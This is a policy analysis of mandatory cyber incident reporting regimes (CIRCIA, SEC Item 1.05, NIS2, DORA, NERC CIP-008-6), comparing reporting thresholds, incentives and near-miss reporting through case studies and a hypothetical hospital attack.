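# Designing mandatory incident reporting: lessons from cybersecurity for frontier AI

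## What is mandatory incident reporting, and why did voluntary sharing give way to it?

Mandatory incident reporting is a legal duty to report the facts of a harmful or dangerous event to a government body. Such duties are older than computer security. In the United States, makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration when a product may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and operators of nuclear reactors have a similar duty to their own regulator. Over the past decade, governments have extended the duty to cyberattacks on power companies, banks, hospitals and many other organizations. More recently, several US states have applied it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

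A cyber incident is an event that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or the information on it. For example, a thief might copy patient records, or a gang might shut down a hospital's booking system with ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays). Large organizations face break-in attempts constantly, so every reporting law needs a threshold for which events an organization must report. An incident report is the notice the organization sends, and a covered entity is an organization that must send one.

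In the United States, who receives an incident report depends mostly on the industry. *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains that defense contractors report to the Department of Defense, telephone companies report outages to the Federal Communications Commission, and banks report to whichever agency supervises them. Federal civilian agencies must notify CISA within one hour of discovering an incident. IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex federal report finds* (2023) gives a total of 45 active requirements across 22 federal agencies, with seven more on the way. All 50 states also have data breach laws. One attack on one company can therefore lead to several reports with different forms and deadlines.

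The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), whose reporting duties are not yet in force, sets out what happens after a report is filed. Suppose a water utility files a report. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has 24 hours to make it available to the federal agency responsible for the water sector and to other appropriate agencies. Any federal agency that receives a cyber incident report must also pass it to CISA within 24 hours. If the threat is still active, CISA must immediately search the report for indicators, which are traces such as a hostile internet address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. It then removes whatever identifies the utility and circulates the indicators with advice on defense. CISA reviews significant incidents more fully, and every quarter it must publish anonymized findings from the reports it has received.

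### Four purposes, four designs

Governments want incident reports for different reasons, and the reason affects nearly every detail of the law. When CISA asked for comments on CIRCIA, one respondent, G. Rattray, pointed out that a regime meant to characterize threats would need different reports from one meant to understand vulnerabilities. Reporting laws mostly serve four purposes: helping the victim, warning others, learning from trends, and supporting enforcement.

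One purpose of incident reporting is to get help to the victim. When ransomware locks a hospital's systems, the useful report is a phone call made before anyone knows how the intruder got in, giving a contact name and a rough account of what has stopped working. Errors hardly matter, because the responders will look for themselves. But response teams are small, so a law with only this purpose would cover only grave incidents.

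To warn other organizations, a report has to arrive fast and carry technical detail, because an intruder who enters one law firm through a flaw in its file-transfer software can enter every other firm that runs the same software, perhaps the same night. The other firms have little use for the victim's name. Even a failed attack is worth reporting if the technique is new. "One organization's detection is another's protection," CISA's Chris Butera said in a statement quoted in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

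For an official studying trends, a complete report after a month is more useful than a guess after a day. To find out whether a safeguard lowers ransomware losses at water utilities, the official needs hundreds of reports on a standard form, from small and large utilities, with causes that investigators may take weeks to establish. It also matters which victims report. In an earlier review of studies on the cost of cyber incidents, CISA warned that data from whichever victims happen to be available cannot support general conclusions.

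For enforcement, police want evidence against the attackers, and a regulator may want to know whether the victim itself broke security rules, for example by leaving a known flaw open for a year. For the regulator's purpose, the report must name the company and give the dates of the events, the company must keep its logs, and false statements must carry a penalty. But enforcement against the victim can make reports less useful for the other purposes. A company that expects a regulator to treat its report as a confession will have its lawyers write it, and they have every reason to delay it and leave out detail.

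Existing laws differ along these lines. CISA observed that regimes for national or economic security tend to set shorter deadlines and nearly always direct reports to a federal agency, whereas regimes for privacy or consumer protection often require notice to the people affected. CIRCIA doesn't explicitly state its purpose, but CISA inferred mainly security goals and drew two design principles from them. It needs enough reports to see patterns, and it needs them soon enough to warn others. CISA conceded that fast reporting has drawbacks, since a victim's first account is often wrong and the people writing it are also dealing with an intruder. Its solution is staged reporting, in which victims send a short early notice and then fuller reports as the facts emerge.

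### Why victims kept quiet

From the late 1990s, the United States tried to get these benefits through voluntary sharing. Industries set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, where members such as banks or power companies exchange threat intelligence (information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, which helps others defend themselves). Congress then passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which protects companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share threat information with one another or with the government (The News International, *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information*, 2026).

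Companies in both arrangements mostly share indicators. A bank can pass on a hostile address that it blocked without admitting that anyone got in. A company has less reason to tell the government about a successful attack, because the news may leak, customers may leave and lawyers may sue, while most of the benefit goes to other companies.

In a hypothetical case, a company finds an intruder on its network. Reporting the incident would cost it $200,000, counting staff time, legal fees and the risk of lost business and lawsuits, and would bring government help worth $50,000. A hundred other companies run the same software, and each faces a 5% chance of losing $1 million to the same attacker. A prompt warning would cut that chance to 3%, which is worth $20,000 to each company, or $2 million in all. Reporting would therefore leave the companies together $1.85 million better off, but the victim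 does not report because it would be $150,000 worse off.

These companies would all be better off if they all reported, but each still has a financial reason to stay silent. Suppose that over some years each of the 101 companies is the first victim of one such attack. If all of them report, each bears a net cost of $150,000 once and receives a hundred warnings worth $2 million in total, for a gain of $1.85 million. A company that receives the warnings but hides its own intrusion gains the full $2 million. Each company is $150,000 better off staying silent whatever the others do, which makes this what economists call a public goods problem.

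In the same example, legal protection alone may not make reporting worthwhile. If $120,000 of the cost came from fear of lawsuits and a new law removed it entirely, reporting would still cost $80,000 and return $50,000, so staying silent would save $30,000. A fine for concealment can make reporting the better choice, but its deterrent effect is proportional to the chance of discovery. If the government discovers one concealed incident in ten, the fine has to exceed $1.5 million without the legal protection and $300,000 with it. That is a fairly strong reason to combine a reporting duty with legal protection in a single law.

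Real companies are less calculating than this. Members of a small sharing center know one another, and a member that receives information without sharing any may find that the others stop sharing with it. A security company can also improve its reputation by disclosing an attack well. But these motives are weaker when the beneficiaries are many and are strangers to the victim, as is usual when thousands of organizations run the same software.

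### SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and the 2022 law

People were arguing for mandatory reporting before the attacks that made it politically urgent. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to review US cyber strategy, argued that the government needed comprehensive data to detect coordinated campaigns but had no mandate to collect it reliably at the necessary scale.

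In December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that intruders had broken into its network. Its investigators found that they had entered through a tampered update to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. Around 18,000 organizations had installed the update. The attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had used it to break into about nine federal agencies and a hundred companies, and had been active for most of the year. No general federal law required FireEye to tell the government. If it had removed the intruders without telling anyone, the operation might have continued for months. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing on the attack that threat intelligence is "always about connecting dots", and that the information was spread among many different parties.

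The case is a weaker argument for a reporting duty than its fame suggests, because victims can't report an intrusion they haven't noticed. The federal agencies among the victims already had to report incidents to CISA within an hour, but most of them had noticed nothing. A wider duty might have brought partial sightings together. For example, the security firm Volexity had fought the same intruders at a think tank in the summer of 2020 without establishing how they got in.

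The Colonial Pipeline attack exposed a different weakness. In May 2021 ransomware struck the business network of Colonial, whose pipeline carries close to half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers queued at filling stations. Colonial contacted the FBI but not CISA, whose acting director told senators that the FBI had brought his agency in. CISA is responsible for warning other operators, yet it depended on the FBI to pass on the news. CIRCIA addresses this by requiring agencies to share reports with each other within 24 hours, and it adds a separate duty to report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

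Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* traces CIRCIA to concern after these two attacks that voluntary reporting had left the government unaware of major incidents. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then raised fears of attacks on American infrastructure. President Biden signed the law on March 15, 2022. Besides the ransom reports, it requires covered entities to report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred.

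### The case for leaving it voluntary

Many companies would still prefer a voluntary system. Their best argument is that a company in trouble will speak frankly to an agency that cannot punish it. If reporting is compulsory, the report becomes a legal filing, which the company's lawyers will check for anything that could hurt it later. The government then receives more reports but may learn less. Mandatory reporting also takes people away from fighting the intruder, often to give several agencies the same facts. The law firm Wiley argued in *CISAs Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements Would Hit a Range of Industries* that CISA's proposal may go beyond what Congress envisioned and clearly overlaps with existing duties. Other critics warned CISA that too many reports would make the important ones hard to find. And if fear of lawsuits keeps victims from reporting, the government can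 reduce that fear without compelling anyone to report.

The Trump administration is trying this last approach alongside CIRCIA. In a memo of December 7, 2026, the White House gave agencies 12 months to encourage companies to share incidents they have no legal obligation to disclose, and asked agencies to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, reports that 35 industry groups have asked Congress to extend similar safeguards in the 2015 Act, which a stopgap keeps in force only until December. The memo is also evidence against a purely voluntary system. More than a decade after the 2015 Act, the government still worries that it knows too little about growing threats,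 as Geller (2026) notes in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*.

CISA replied to concerns about a flood of reports by saying that good software and a well-designed form can handle large volumes, and that it worries more about receiving too few reports than too many. It forecasts a modest volume of 210,525 reports from 316,244 covered entities between 2023 and 2033, or about two reports for every three entities over eleven years. It estimates that the rule will cost industry $1.4 billion, or roughly $4,400 per entity over the whole period, and the largest part of that is the cost of becoming familiar with the rule. CISA made these estimates for its own proposal, and an average can hide heavy costs for some firms. The estimates suggest that most entities could bear the cost, but they cannot establish that the rule is worth it, because CISA described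 the benefits largely in qualitative terms.

Duplicate reporting is a real burden, but the remedy is to merge reports. CIRCIA allows a company to skip the report to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

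The worry that companies will be less frank when reporting is mandatory is harder to answer. In CIRCIA, Congress tried to address it by limiting how agencies may use a report and by protecting companies from lawsuits over the act of reporting, and it gave voluntary reports the same protections. Nobody knows yet whether this is enough, because no company has filed a mandatory report under the law. But voluntary reports come mostly from companies with little to lose, so an agency that relies on them sees too few incidents and an unrepresentative sample. This matters least when the purpose of a report is to get help, since victims who need help already have a reason to call. It matters a great deal for issuing warnings and tracking trends, and for those purposes the case for mandatory reporting seems stronger.

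### Where the laws stand

CIRCIA's requirements don't apply until CISA issues a final rule. The agency published its proposal in April 2024, missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and later aimed for September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026. The rule was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino, and no final text had appeared by early December. The draft is not public, and *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, also from Wiley, says it is unclear how much CISA has changed its proposal. In the meantime, CISA encourages companies to report voluntarily, according to its *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)*.

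Other regimes got further sooner. The US securities rule stands somewhat apart from them, because its intended readers are investors.

| Regime | Who reports, and to whom | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US, 2022) | Critical infrastructure operators, to CISA | Warning and trends | Final rule at the White House since October 1, 2026; no duty yet |
| US securities rule (2023) | Listed companies, to investors in a public filing | Informing investors | Filings began in December 2023 |
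| NIS2 (EU directive, 2022) | Essential and important organizations, to a national authority or response team | Help, warning and supervision | National laws due in October 2024; many countries were late |
| DORA (EU regulation, 2022) | Financial firms, to their financial supervisor | Supervision and financial stability | Applied since January 2025 |
| Australia's ransom payment rule (2024) | Larger businesses and critical infrastructure operators that pay a ransom, to the national government | Trends and warning | Duty began in May 2025 |

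## Which incidents are serious enough to report?

Lawmakers have tried three kinds of threshold. The US securities rule uses materiality, which means a listed company must report an incident that a reasonable investor would consider important. CISA's proposal under CIRCIA describes harmful effects, using words such as "substantial" and "serious". European regulations for digital and financial firms rely heavily on bright-line criteria, such as the number of users affected or the hours of outage, which anyone can check without judgment.

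The differences are easier to see when all three are applied to the same attack. The victim in this example is a hypothetical hospital group with 900 beds, a US stock market listing, annual revenue of $2 billion and annual profit of $100 million.

- **Day 0:** Attackers enter the group's network through the company that runs its IT.
- **Day 9:** Staff notice odd log-ins.
- **Day 10:** Ransomware encrypts the appointment scheduling system for six hours.
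- **Day 12:** Investigators find that the attackers copied 120,000 patient records.
- **Day 14:** The group pays a ransom.
- **Day 40:** Investigators establish how the attackers got in.

### What would an investor want to know?

The Supreme Court defined materiality in two securities cases. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), shareholders complained that a document asking for their votes on a sale of the company's assets left out facts about the buyer's influence over the company. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court chose a fairly demanding test because it feared that managers would otherwise "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

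*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied that it was in merger talks while it was holding them, and shareholders who had sold their shares in the meantime sued. Some lower courts had used a bright line, under which talks were immaterial until the two sides agreed on price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected it. The importance of an uncertain event, it held, depends on a balance between the probability that the event will occur and its expected magnitude, seen against the company's activity as a whole. As a rough formula:

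weight of an uncertain event ≈ probability × magnitude

The Court spoke of balancing rather than multiplying, and it set no figure above which an event becomes material.

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form US companies use to announce major events between regular reports, applies this test to cyber incidents. A company must disclose an incident once it decides the incident is material. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expects companies to consider harm to reputation and customer relationships as well as direct costs.

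By day 14 the hospital group has spent $5 million, including the ransom. Patients may also sue, and the group's lawyers estimate a 20% chance of a $60 million settlement, which adds an expected cost of $12 million. The lawyers will probably advise filing if they compare the $17 million total with a year's profit, of which it is 17%, but may not if they compare it with a year's revenue, of which it is less than 1%. If they had put the chance of a settlement at 5%, the total would be $8 million, and nobody could prove on day 14 that their estimate was wrong.

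The test also depends on the size of the company. For a company with a yearly profit of $20 billion, $17 million is less than a tenth of one percent, even though the same 120,000 patients have lost their records. Such a test makes sense if the aim is to inform investors. It works badly for warnings and trend data, because the largest companies, whose failures can affect the most people, can leave larger incidents unreported than smaller companies can.

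### CIRCIA's list of impacts

CISA's 2024 proposal looks at what happened to the victim's systems and services. A covered entity would have to report a "substantial cyber incident", defined as one that leads to at least one of these:

1. a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of its information system or network;
2. a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operational systems and processes;
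3. a disruption of its ability to do business, run industrial operations or deliver goods or services;
4. unauthorized access that came through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud company or the maker of a tampered software update.

The impact must actually have occurred, so an attack that a firewall stops does not count. The attacker's technique is irrelevant to the first three branches. Some commenters wanted CISA to count only incidents on critical systems. CISA declined, partly because each company would first have to decide which of its systems were critical.

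Most of the difficulty comes from adjectives such as "substantial". CISA explains that whether a loss is substantial will depend on factors such as its type, volume, impact and duration, and it gives no figures. The third branch has no such adjective, but CISA interprets it as requiring some degree of seriousness, which excludes trivial disruptions.

To help companies judge, CISA lists ten incidents that would probably qualify and five that probably would not. The first list includes an attack that disrupts emergency calls and one that significantly raises the risk of a chemical release at a water plant. The second includes a stolen password that is useless without a second log-in step, and malicious software that an antivirus program quarantines before it can run. CISA says the lists are only a guide, because context matters. For example, a public website going down for a few minutes is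 normally minor, but it may be significant for a company that provides email through its website.

The hospital group would be a covered entity, since the proposal includes any hospital with 100 or more beds. On day 9 it is unclear whether the incident is serious enough to report. CISA says an intruder's persistent access would typically be a substantial loss of confidentiality. The intruders have been inside for nine days, but the staff don't know that yet, and the odd log-ins might also come from a doctor working at night.

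It isn't obvious whether the group must report on day 10. CISA's list of probable cases includes any incident that encrypts a core business system, but its list of improbable ones includes "short-term unavailability of a business system". Six hours without scheduling could fit either description. The group probably must report, because the encryption example has no minimum duration and a hospital that can't see its appointments can't deliver much of its care, though a reluctant lawyer could argue for waiting. By day 12 that argument no longer holds, because CISA says a large-scale data breach would typically qualify.

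### Counting users, hours and euros

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets numerical thresholds for reporting incidents under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, for certain digital businesses. These include cloud companies, data centers and managed service providers, which run other organizations' IT. The regulation would therefore apply to the hospital group's IT provider if that company operated in the EU, but not to a hospital. Hospitals use the directive's own qualitative criteria, which are severe operational disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people.

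DORA's figures for banks, insurers and other financial firms are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024).

| Measure | NIS2 figures for managed service providers | DORA figures |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower | Costs and losses above €100,000 |
| Time | Complete outage of more than 30 minutes | Incident longer than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime of a service supporting a critical function |
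| People | Limited service for more than one hour for over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller | Over 10% of the clients using the service, or over 100,000 clients |
| Transactions | None | Over 10% of the daily average number or value |
| Geography | None | Effects in two or more EU countries |
| Intrusion | Suspected malicious access that could cause severe disruption | Malicious access that may lead to data losses |

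The table leaves out several criteria. Under the NIS2 regulation, a death, considerable damage to someone's health or the theft of trade secrets is also enough to make an incident reportable. DORA counts reputational damage, harm to important data and effects on a financial firm's business partners.

Under the NIS2 regulation, an incident is reportable if it meets any single criterion. Under DORA, an incident must first affect critical services, and malicious access to the firm's systems is enough to meet this condition. The incident is then "major" if that access may lead to data losses or if the incident crosses at least two of the other thresholds. Requiring two thresholds excludes incidents such as a three-hour outage that costs €20,000 and affects a few hundred customers.

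The European Commission set the threshold at the lower of €500,000 and 5% of turnover, so the percentage only affects companies with a turnover below €10 million. A provider with a turnover of €4 million reaches the threshold at €200,000. For a company with the hospital group's revenue, €500,000 is about 0.03% of a year's turnover, and a modest incident could cost that much in consultants' fees alone. Large companies therefore have the least room to stay silent under this rule, the opposite of their position under materiality.

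### The same attack under each test

Neither European regulation would bind the hospital group, but its timeline can still be set against their figures as if they did.

| Test | Day 9: odd log-ins | Day 10: scheduling encrypted for six hours | Day 12: 120,000 records copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materiality | No | Probably not | Arguable |
| CIRCIA proposal | Only if staff reasonably believe an intruder has serious access | Probably | Yes |
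| NIS2 figures | Only if staff suspect malicious access that could cause severe disruption | Yes, more than 30 minutes | Yes |
| DORA figures | Only if staff recognize malicious access that may lead to data losses | Yes | Yes |

On day 10 the incident crosses two DORA thresholds, because six hours of downtime exceeds the two-hour limit and the response will almost certainly cost more than €100,000. Whether it must be reported under DORA therefore doesn't depend on who the intruders are or what they took. On day 12 the figure of 120,000 patients puts the incident over a third threshold.

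The ransom on day 14 changes little under these tests, though CIRCIA requires a separate report of the payment. The discovery on day 40 would matter under CIRCIA's supplier branch if nothing else about the attack had qualified.

The hospital group would therefore report by day 10 under the European figures, between day 10 and day 12 under CIRCIA's proposal, and after day 12, or never, under the materiality standard. If reports are meant to warn others, the delay matters because the same attackers may be inside another hospital that uses the same IT provider. An investor loses much less by waiting until the company understands what happened.

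No test gives a clear answer on day 9. The European regulations set numerical thresholds for only some of their criteria, and the clauses that could apply early in an intrusion rely on words such as "suspected" and "capable". Such wording is hard to avoid because an intruder who is still looking around has not yet had any effects that can be counted.

### Missed incidents and needless reports

Any threshold will miss some incidents that could have helped the government warn others, and will require some reports that nobody needs, which take companies time to write and officials time to read. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed incidents but more needless reports, so the right level depends on how much harm each error does.

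Suppose that 1,000 incidents occur in a year and that 20 of them contain information that could protect other organizations. A timely warning is worth $2 million, as in the earlier example of the hundred companies, and each report costs the company and the government a combined $10,000. A narrow threshold brings in 100 reports, including 10 of the 20 valuable ones, while a broad threshold brings in 800, including 19.

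With only 100 reports to read under the narrow threshold, officials spot nine of the ten valuable ones. This produces warnings worth $18 million at a cost of $1 million, a net gain of $17 million. The broad threshold costs $8 million, so it needs to produce warnings worth $25 million to do equally well. Officials would have to spot 12.5 of the 19 valuable reports, or about 66%. The broad threshold is clearly better if improved software lets them find 80%, but worse if the extra reading means they find only half.

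In this example, the cost of the paperwork matters less than whether officials can still find the important reports. Even if reports cost nothing, the broad threshold would still need a success rate of about 47%. CISA and its critics disagree largely about this rate, which neither side has measured.

The calculation also assumes that companies apply the threshold honestly and in the same way, which depends partly on how the law words it.

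### How companies behave when they must judge

A threshold that depends on the company's judgment makes delay more likely, because the company needs facts before it can judge and controls how fast it looks for them. The hospital group can't estimate the cost of lawsuits until it knows whose records are gone. Its executives also have a reason to investigate slowly, since finding the incident material leads to a public announcement. Such a threshold also makes reporting less consistent, because two honest companies can weigh the same facts differently, as the lawyers did with the chance of a settlement.

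The first filings under Item 1.05 show inconsistency, but in a surprising direction. The rule took effect for most companies on December 18, 2023. On that day the clothing company VF reported an attack that had disrupted its orders before Christmas and said it was having a material impact on operations. Several of the companies that followed used the same item for incidents that they had not found to be material:

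- Microsoft reported in January 2024 that Russian state hackers had read the emails of senior executives. It said the incident had not had a material impact on its operations, and it had not determined whether a financial impact was likely.
- Hewlett Packard Enterprise reported an intrusion into its email by the same group a few days later, in similar terms.
- Prudential Financial, an insurer, said in February that an intrusion had not had a material impact on its operations.
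- UnitedHealth, which owns the payment processor Change Healthcare, reported an attack that month without having determined that it was likely to be material. The attack cost it about $3 billion in 2024 and exposed the data of roughly 190 million people.

The two email intrusions make a useful comparison because the same attackers carried out both and the harm was similar. Microsoft filed a week after detecting the intrusion. Hewlett Packard Enterprise filed six weeks after it was told of the problem, although the rule took effect a few days into that period.

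Companies probably filed early because filing unnecessarily was less risky than wrongly staying silent. A company that reports a minor incident may be somewhat embarrassed, but one that doesn't report an incident that turns out to be serious may be sued by the SEC and its own shareholders. The safe advice for a lawyer to give a client in the first week of an attack is to file with a disclaimer.

In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who headed the SEC division that handles company filings, encouraged companies to stop announcing incidents under Item 1.05, which is meant for material ones, if the incidents were immaterial or not yet assessed. He suggested using a different item, such as Item 8.01, which covers other events. He was concerned that investors would mistake immaterial incidents for material ones, and that Item 1.05 would lose its value if companies used it for both. Many companies then moved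 their early announcements to Item 8.01.

This evidence has a large gap because it leaves out companies that wrongly decided an incident was immaterial and did not file. The filings do show that a demanding test can produce many reports. Companies respond to the penalties for reporting too much or too little as well as to the test's wording, and they will report almost anything if not reporting is risky enough.

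### How bright lines fail

Bright-line thresholds remove most of this room for argument. If a hospital must report any scheduling outage longer than two hours, an administrator can tell without a lawyer that a six-hour outage qualifies.

But a company that knows the reporting threshold can arrange to stay below it. This is sometimes harmless or even good, as when engineers rush to restore a service within two hours, but a company can also just choose the measurements that keep it below the threshold. Suppose many of the hospital group's patients have two records each. The group could count 120,000 records or perhaps 95,000 people, and only the first figure is above DORA's threshold of 100,000 clients. It could also declare the outage over when a read-only copy of the schedule comes back. Both European regulations make it harder to treat a recurring fault as a series of small incidents, because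 incidents with the same apparent root cause can count together if they happen at least twice in six months.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. In the early 1970s the US Treasury required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, and the figure stayed the same for more than fifty years while prices rose about sevenfold. By 2023 banks were filing more than 20 million of these reports a year. Customers had also learned to split large deposits into smaller ones to avoid the reports, which Congress made a crime in 1986. A cyber threshold could become outdated faster than a dollar threshold because attacks change. Drafters who think mainly of outages will set thresholds based on how long an outage lasts and how many users it affects, and will miss a spy who quietly copies files.

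The 2024 intrusion at Microsoft is one such case. The attackers read a small number of mailboxes, interrupted no service and harmed few customers directly, yet the US government had strong reasons to want to know. A threshold based only on hours of disruption, users affected and losses would probably have missed it. The intrusion clauses in the two European regulations would cover such an attack, but applying them requires judgment that numerical thresholds avoid.

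It seems sensible to combine numerical thresholds that always trigger a report with a clause that calls for judgment about serious incidents the thresholds miss. The thresholds settle most cases quickly and with less dispute. Someone must still have the power to update them, and updating is easier when an agency sets them by regulation than when a legislature writes them into a statute.

### Would CISA drown in reports?

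CISA's proposal has no such figures, which adds to critics' worry about excessive reporting. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (Wiley, 2026) lists among commenters' concerns a definition that would "flood CISA with low-impact reporting". On this view, officials would face the kind of avalanche that the Supreme Court feared for shareholders in *TSC*.

CISA's own forecast is less alarming. Its total of 210,525 reports covers eight years, from 2026 to 2033, and includes ransom and follow-up reports. CISA assumed that 5% of its 316,244 covered entities would have a reportable incident each year, which comes to about 15,800 incidents a year, or 43 a day. That is an average of fewer than three a day in each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. CISA also tried rates of 2% and 10%, which give about 17 and 87 incidents a day.

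These estimates have a weak basis, as CISA largely admits. Defense contractors report incidents at a rate of 0.725%, while a study of cyber losses by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, suggested higher rates. CISA chose a range between them. It forecast ransom payments by drawing a straight line through two years of complaints to the FBI, 649 in 2021 and 870 in 2022, and assuming that every attack led to a payment. The forecast may also understate how often companies will report when in doubt. CISA encourages companies to report or call if they are unsure, and the early Item 1.05 filings suggest that many would.

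CISA argues for broad reporting because it needs enough reports to see patterns. Five reports of the same strange log-in tool from different sectors may reveal a campaign that a single report would not, even if each victim's losses were small. CISA quotes the legal scholar Sandra Schmitz-Berndt, who warned that low reporting levels give "a flawed picture of the threat landscape".

Congress told CISA to consider how sophisticated or novel an attacker's tactics were, but CISA chose to ignore both when it set the threshold. A crude method that causes serious harm is worth a warning, and so is an old method that has come back. The victim also often can't tell in the first days whether a method is new. These are good reasons to ignore novelty but weaker reasons to leave "substantial" undefined, since a rule could ignore novelty and still define how long an outage must last to count.

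Congress set minimum criteria for which incidents must be reported, and CISA may raise that threshold but not lower it. The proposal stays close to the minimum, which CISA considers high enough to exclude routine incidents.

In June 2026 CISA held online town halls on the proposal, having invited examples of incidents that should not count as substantial. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that several speakers said the current standard would lead to over-reporting and swamp the agency with low-value information. CISA did not commit to any changes, but it repeatedly asked for specific language and objective criteria. This suggests that the final rule may contain clearer tests, perhaps some of them numerical. Fein and colleagues still advise companies to expect requirements much like those in the proposal.

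Many speakers also asked CISA to stop using company size to decide who must report. The proposal covers any company in a critical infrastructure sector that is too large to count as a small business, as well as smaller ones that meet a sector's criteria. Dropping the size test would not reduce the number of covered entities by much, because CISA estimates that about 32,000 are covered through their size and the other 285,000 or so through the sector criteria.

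Complaints about cost and complaints about too many reports call for different remedies. CISA expects the proposal to cost $2.6 billion, with $1.4 billion falling on industry and $1.2 billion on the government. Reporting is industry's third-largest cost, after learning the rule and keeping records. Raising the threshold for incidents would give officials fewer reports to read, but it would save most companies little. In a typical year, 95% of covered companies would have nothing to report but would still have to learn the rule. To cut industry's costs substantially, CISA would have to narrow the sector criteria so that the rule covers fewer companies.

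## Should failed attacks and near misses be reported?

Attacks can fail in very different ways, but laws that mention "attempts" or "near misses" often group them together. The table shows how three failed attacks might look at the hospital group.

| Event | Example | What others could learn | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine probing | Software tries common passwords on the group's log-in page | Almost nothing from one case; lists of hostile addresses from many | Constant |
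| Serious attempt that fails | A caller poses as a doctor and persuades the help desk to reset a password, but a second log-in step keeps the caller out | The attacker's method, and which defense worked | Much rarer, with no reliable count |
| Entry without harm | Attackers get in through the IT provider, but staff remove them before they copy or encrypt anything | Which defenses failed, and how far the attackers got | Unknown, because many victims never notice |

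A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, so the term fits both the fake doctor and the harmless entry. It describes routine probing poorly, because such probing has almost no chance of success.

A harmless intrusion can have the same cause as a disastrous one. The SolarWinds attackers never exploited most of the organizations that installed the tampered update, but those organizations had the same vulnerability as the victims. An early report from any of them could have helped all the others.

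A report of a stopped attack can be as valuable as a report of a successful one. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that log-ins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor that someone had planted in XZ Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux. Although no law required him to, Freund published his findings before the tampered version had reached most servers.

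CISA's proposal under CIRCIA would cover many harmless entries but leave reports of blocked attacks voluntary.

### The power grid experiment

The North American power grid provides the clearest test of a duty to report attempts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the grid's reliability standards, overseen in the United States by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Under NERC's old standard, a utility had to report a cyber incident only if it had compromised or disrupted a task that keeps the grid reliable. Utilities reported no incidents in 2015 or 2016. But according to FERC's *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018), a federal response team handled 59 incidents in the energy sector in 2016, although that figure includes oil and gas companies.

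FERC concluded that the standard might understate the threat, and in July 2018 it ordered NERC to require reports of attempts as well. NERC had already recommended counting "zero-consequence incidents that might be precursors to something more serious".

Many in the industry expected a flood of useless reports. The transmission company ITC told FERC that systems with public internet addresses regularly face phishing emails and attempted firewall breaches that have a minuscule chance of success. EnergySec, an energy security group, objected that deciding what counts as an attempt would be "highly subjective". Idaho Power argued that reporting would use up resources it needed for defense. FERC replied that utilities already had to log failed log-ins. It also limited the reporting requirement to the protected zones around important control systems and the equipment that guards access to them,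 where hostile traffic should be much rarer than on an office network.

The new standard, CIP-008-6, took effect in January 2021. A utility must report an actual compromise within one hour of determining that it occurred, and an attempt by the end of the next calendar day. FERC had suggested that an attempt should include any "unauthorized access attempt or other confirmed suspicious activity", but the standard lets each utility write its own criteria. When seeking approval, NERC (2019) explained that it allowed this because traffic that looks alarming on an isolated network may be normal on one connected to a business network. NERC can still challenge criteria it finds unreasonable.

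Utilities have filed few reports: two in 2021, eight in 2022, three in 2023 and three in 2024, according to NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025). All 16 concerned attempts rather than actual compromises. In 2025 NERC received one report, the fewest yet, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026). That makes 17 in five years, or 3.4 a year. To calculate the cost of paperwork, FERC (2020) had assumed that 288 utilities would each file 12 reports a year, or 3,456 in total. The actual number is about a thousandth of that, though FERC did not intend its assumption as a forecast.

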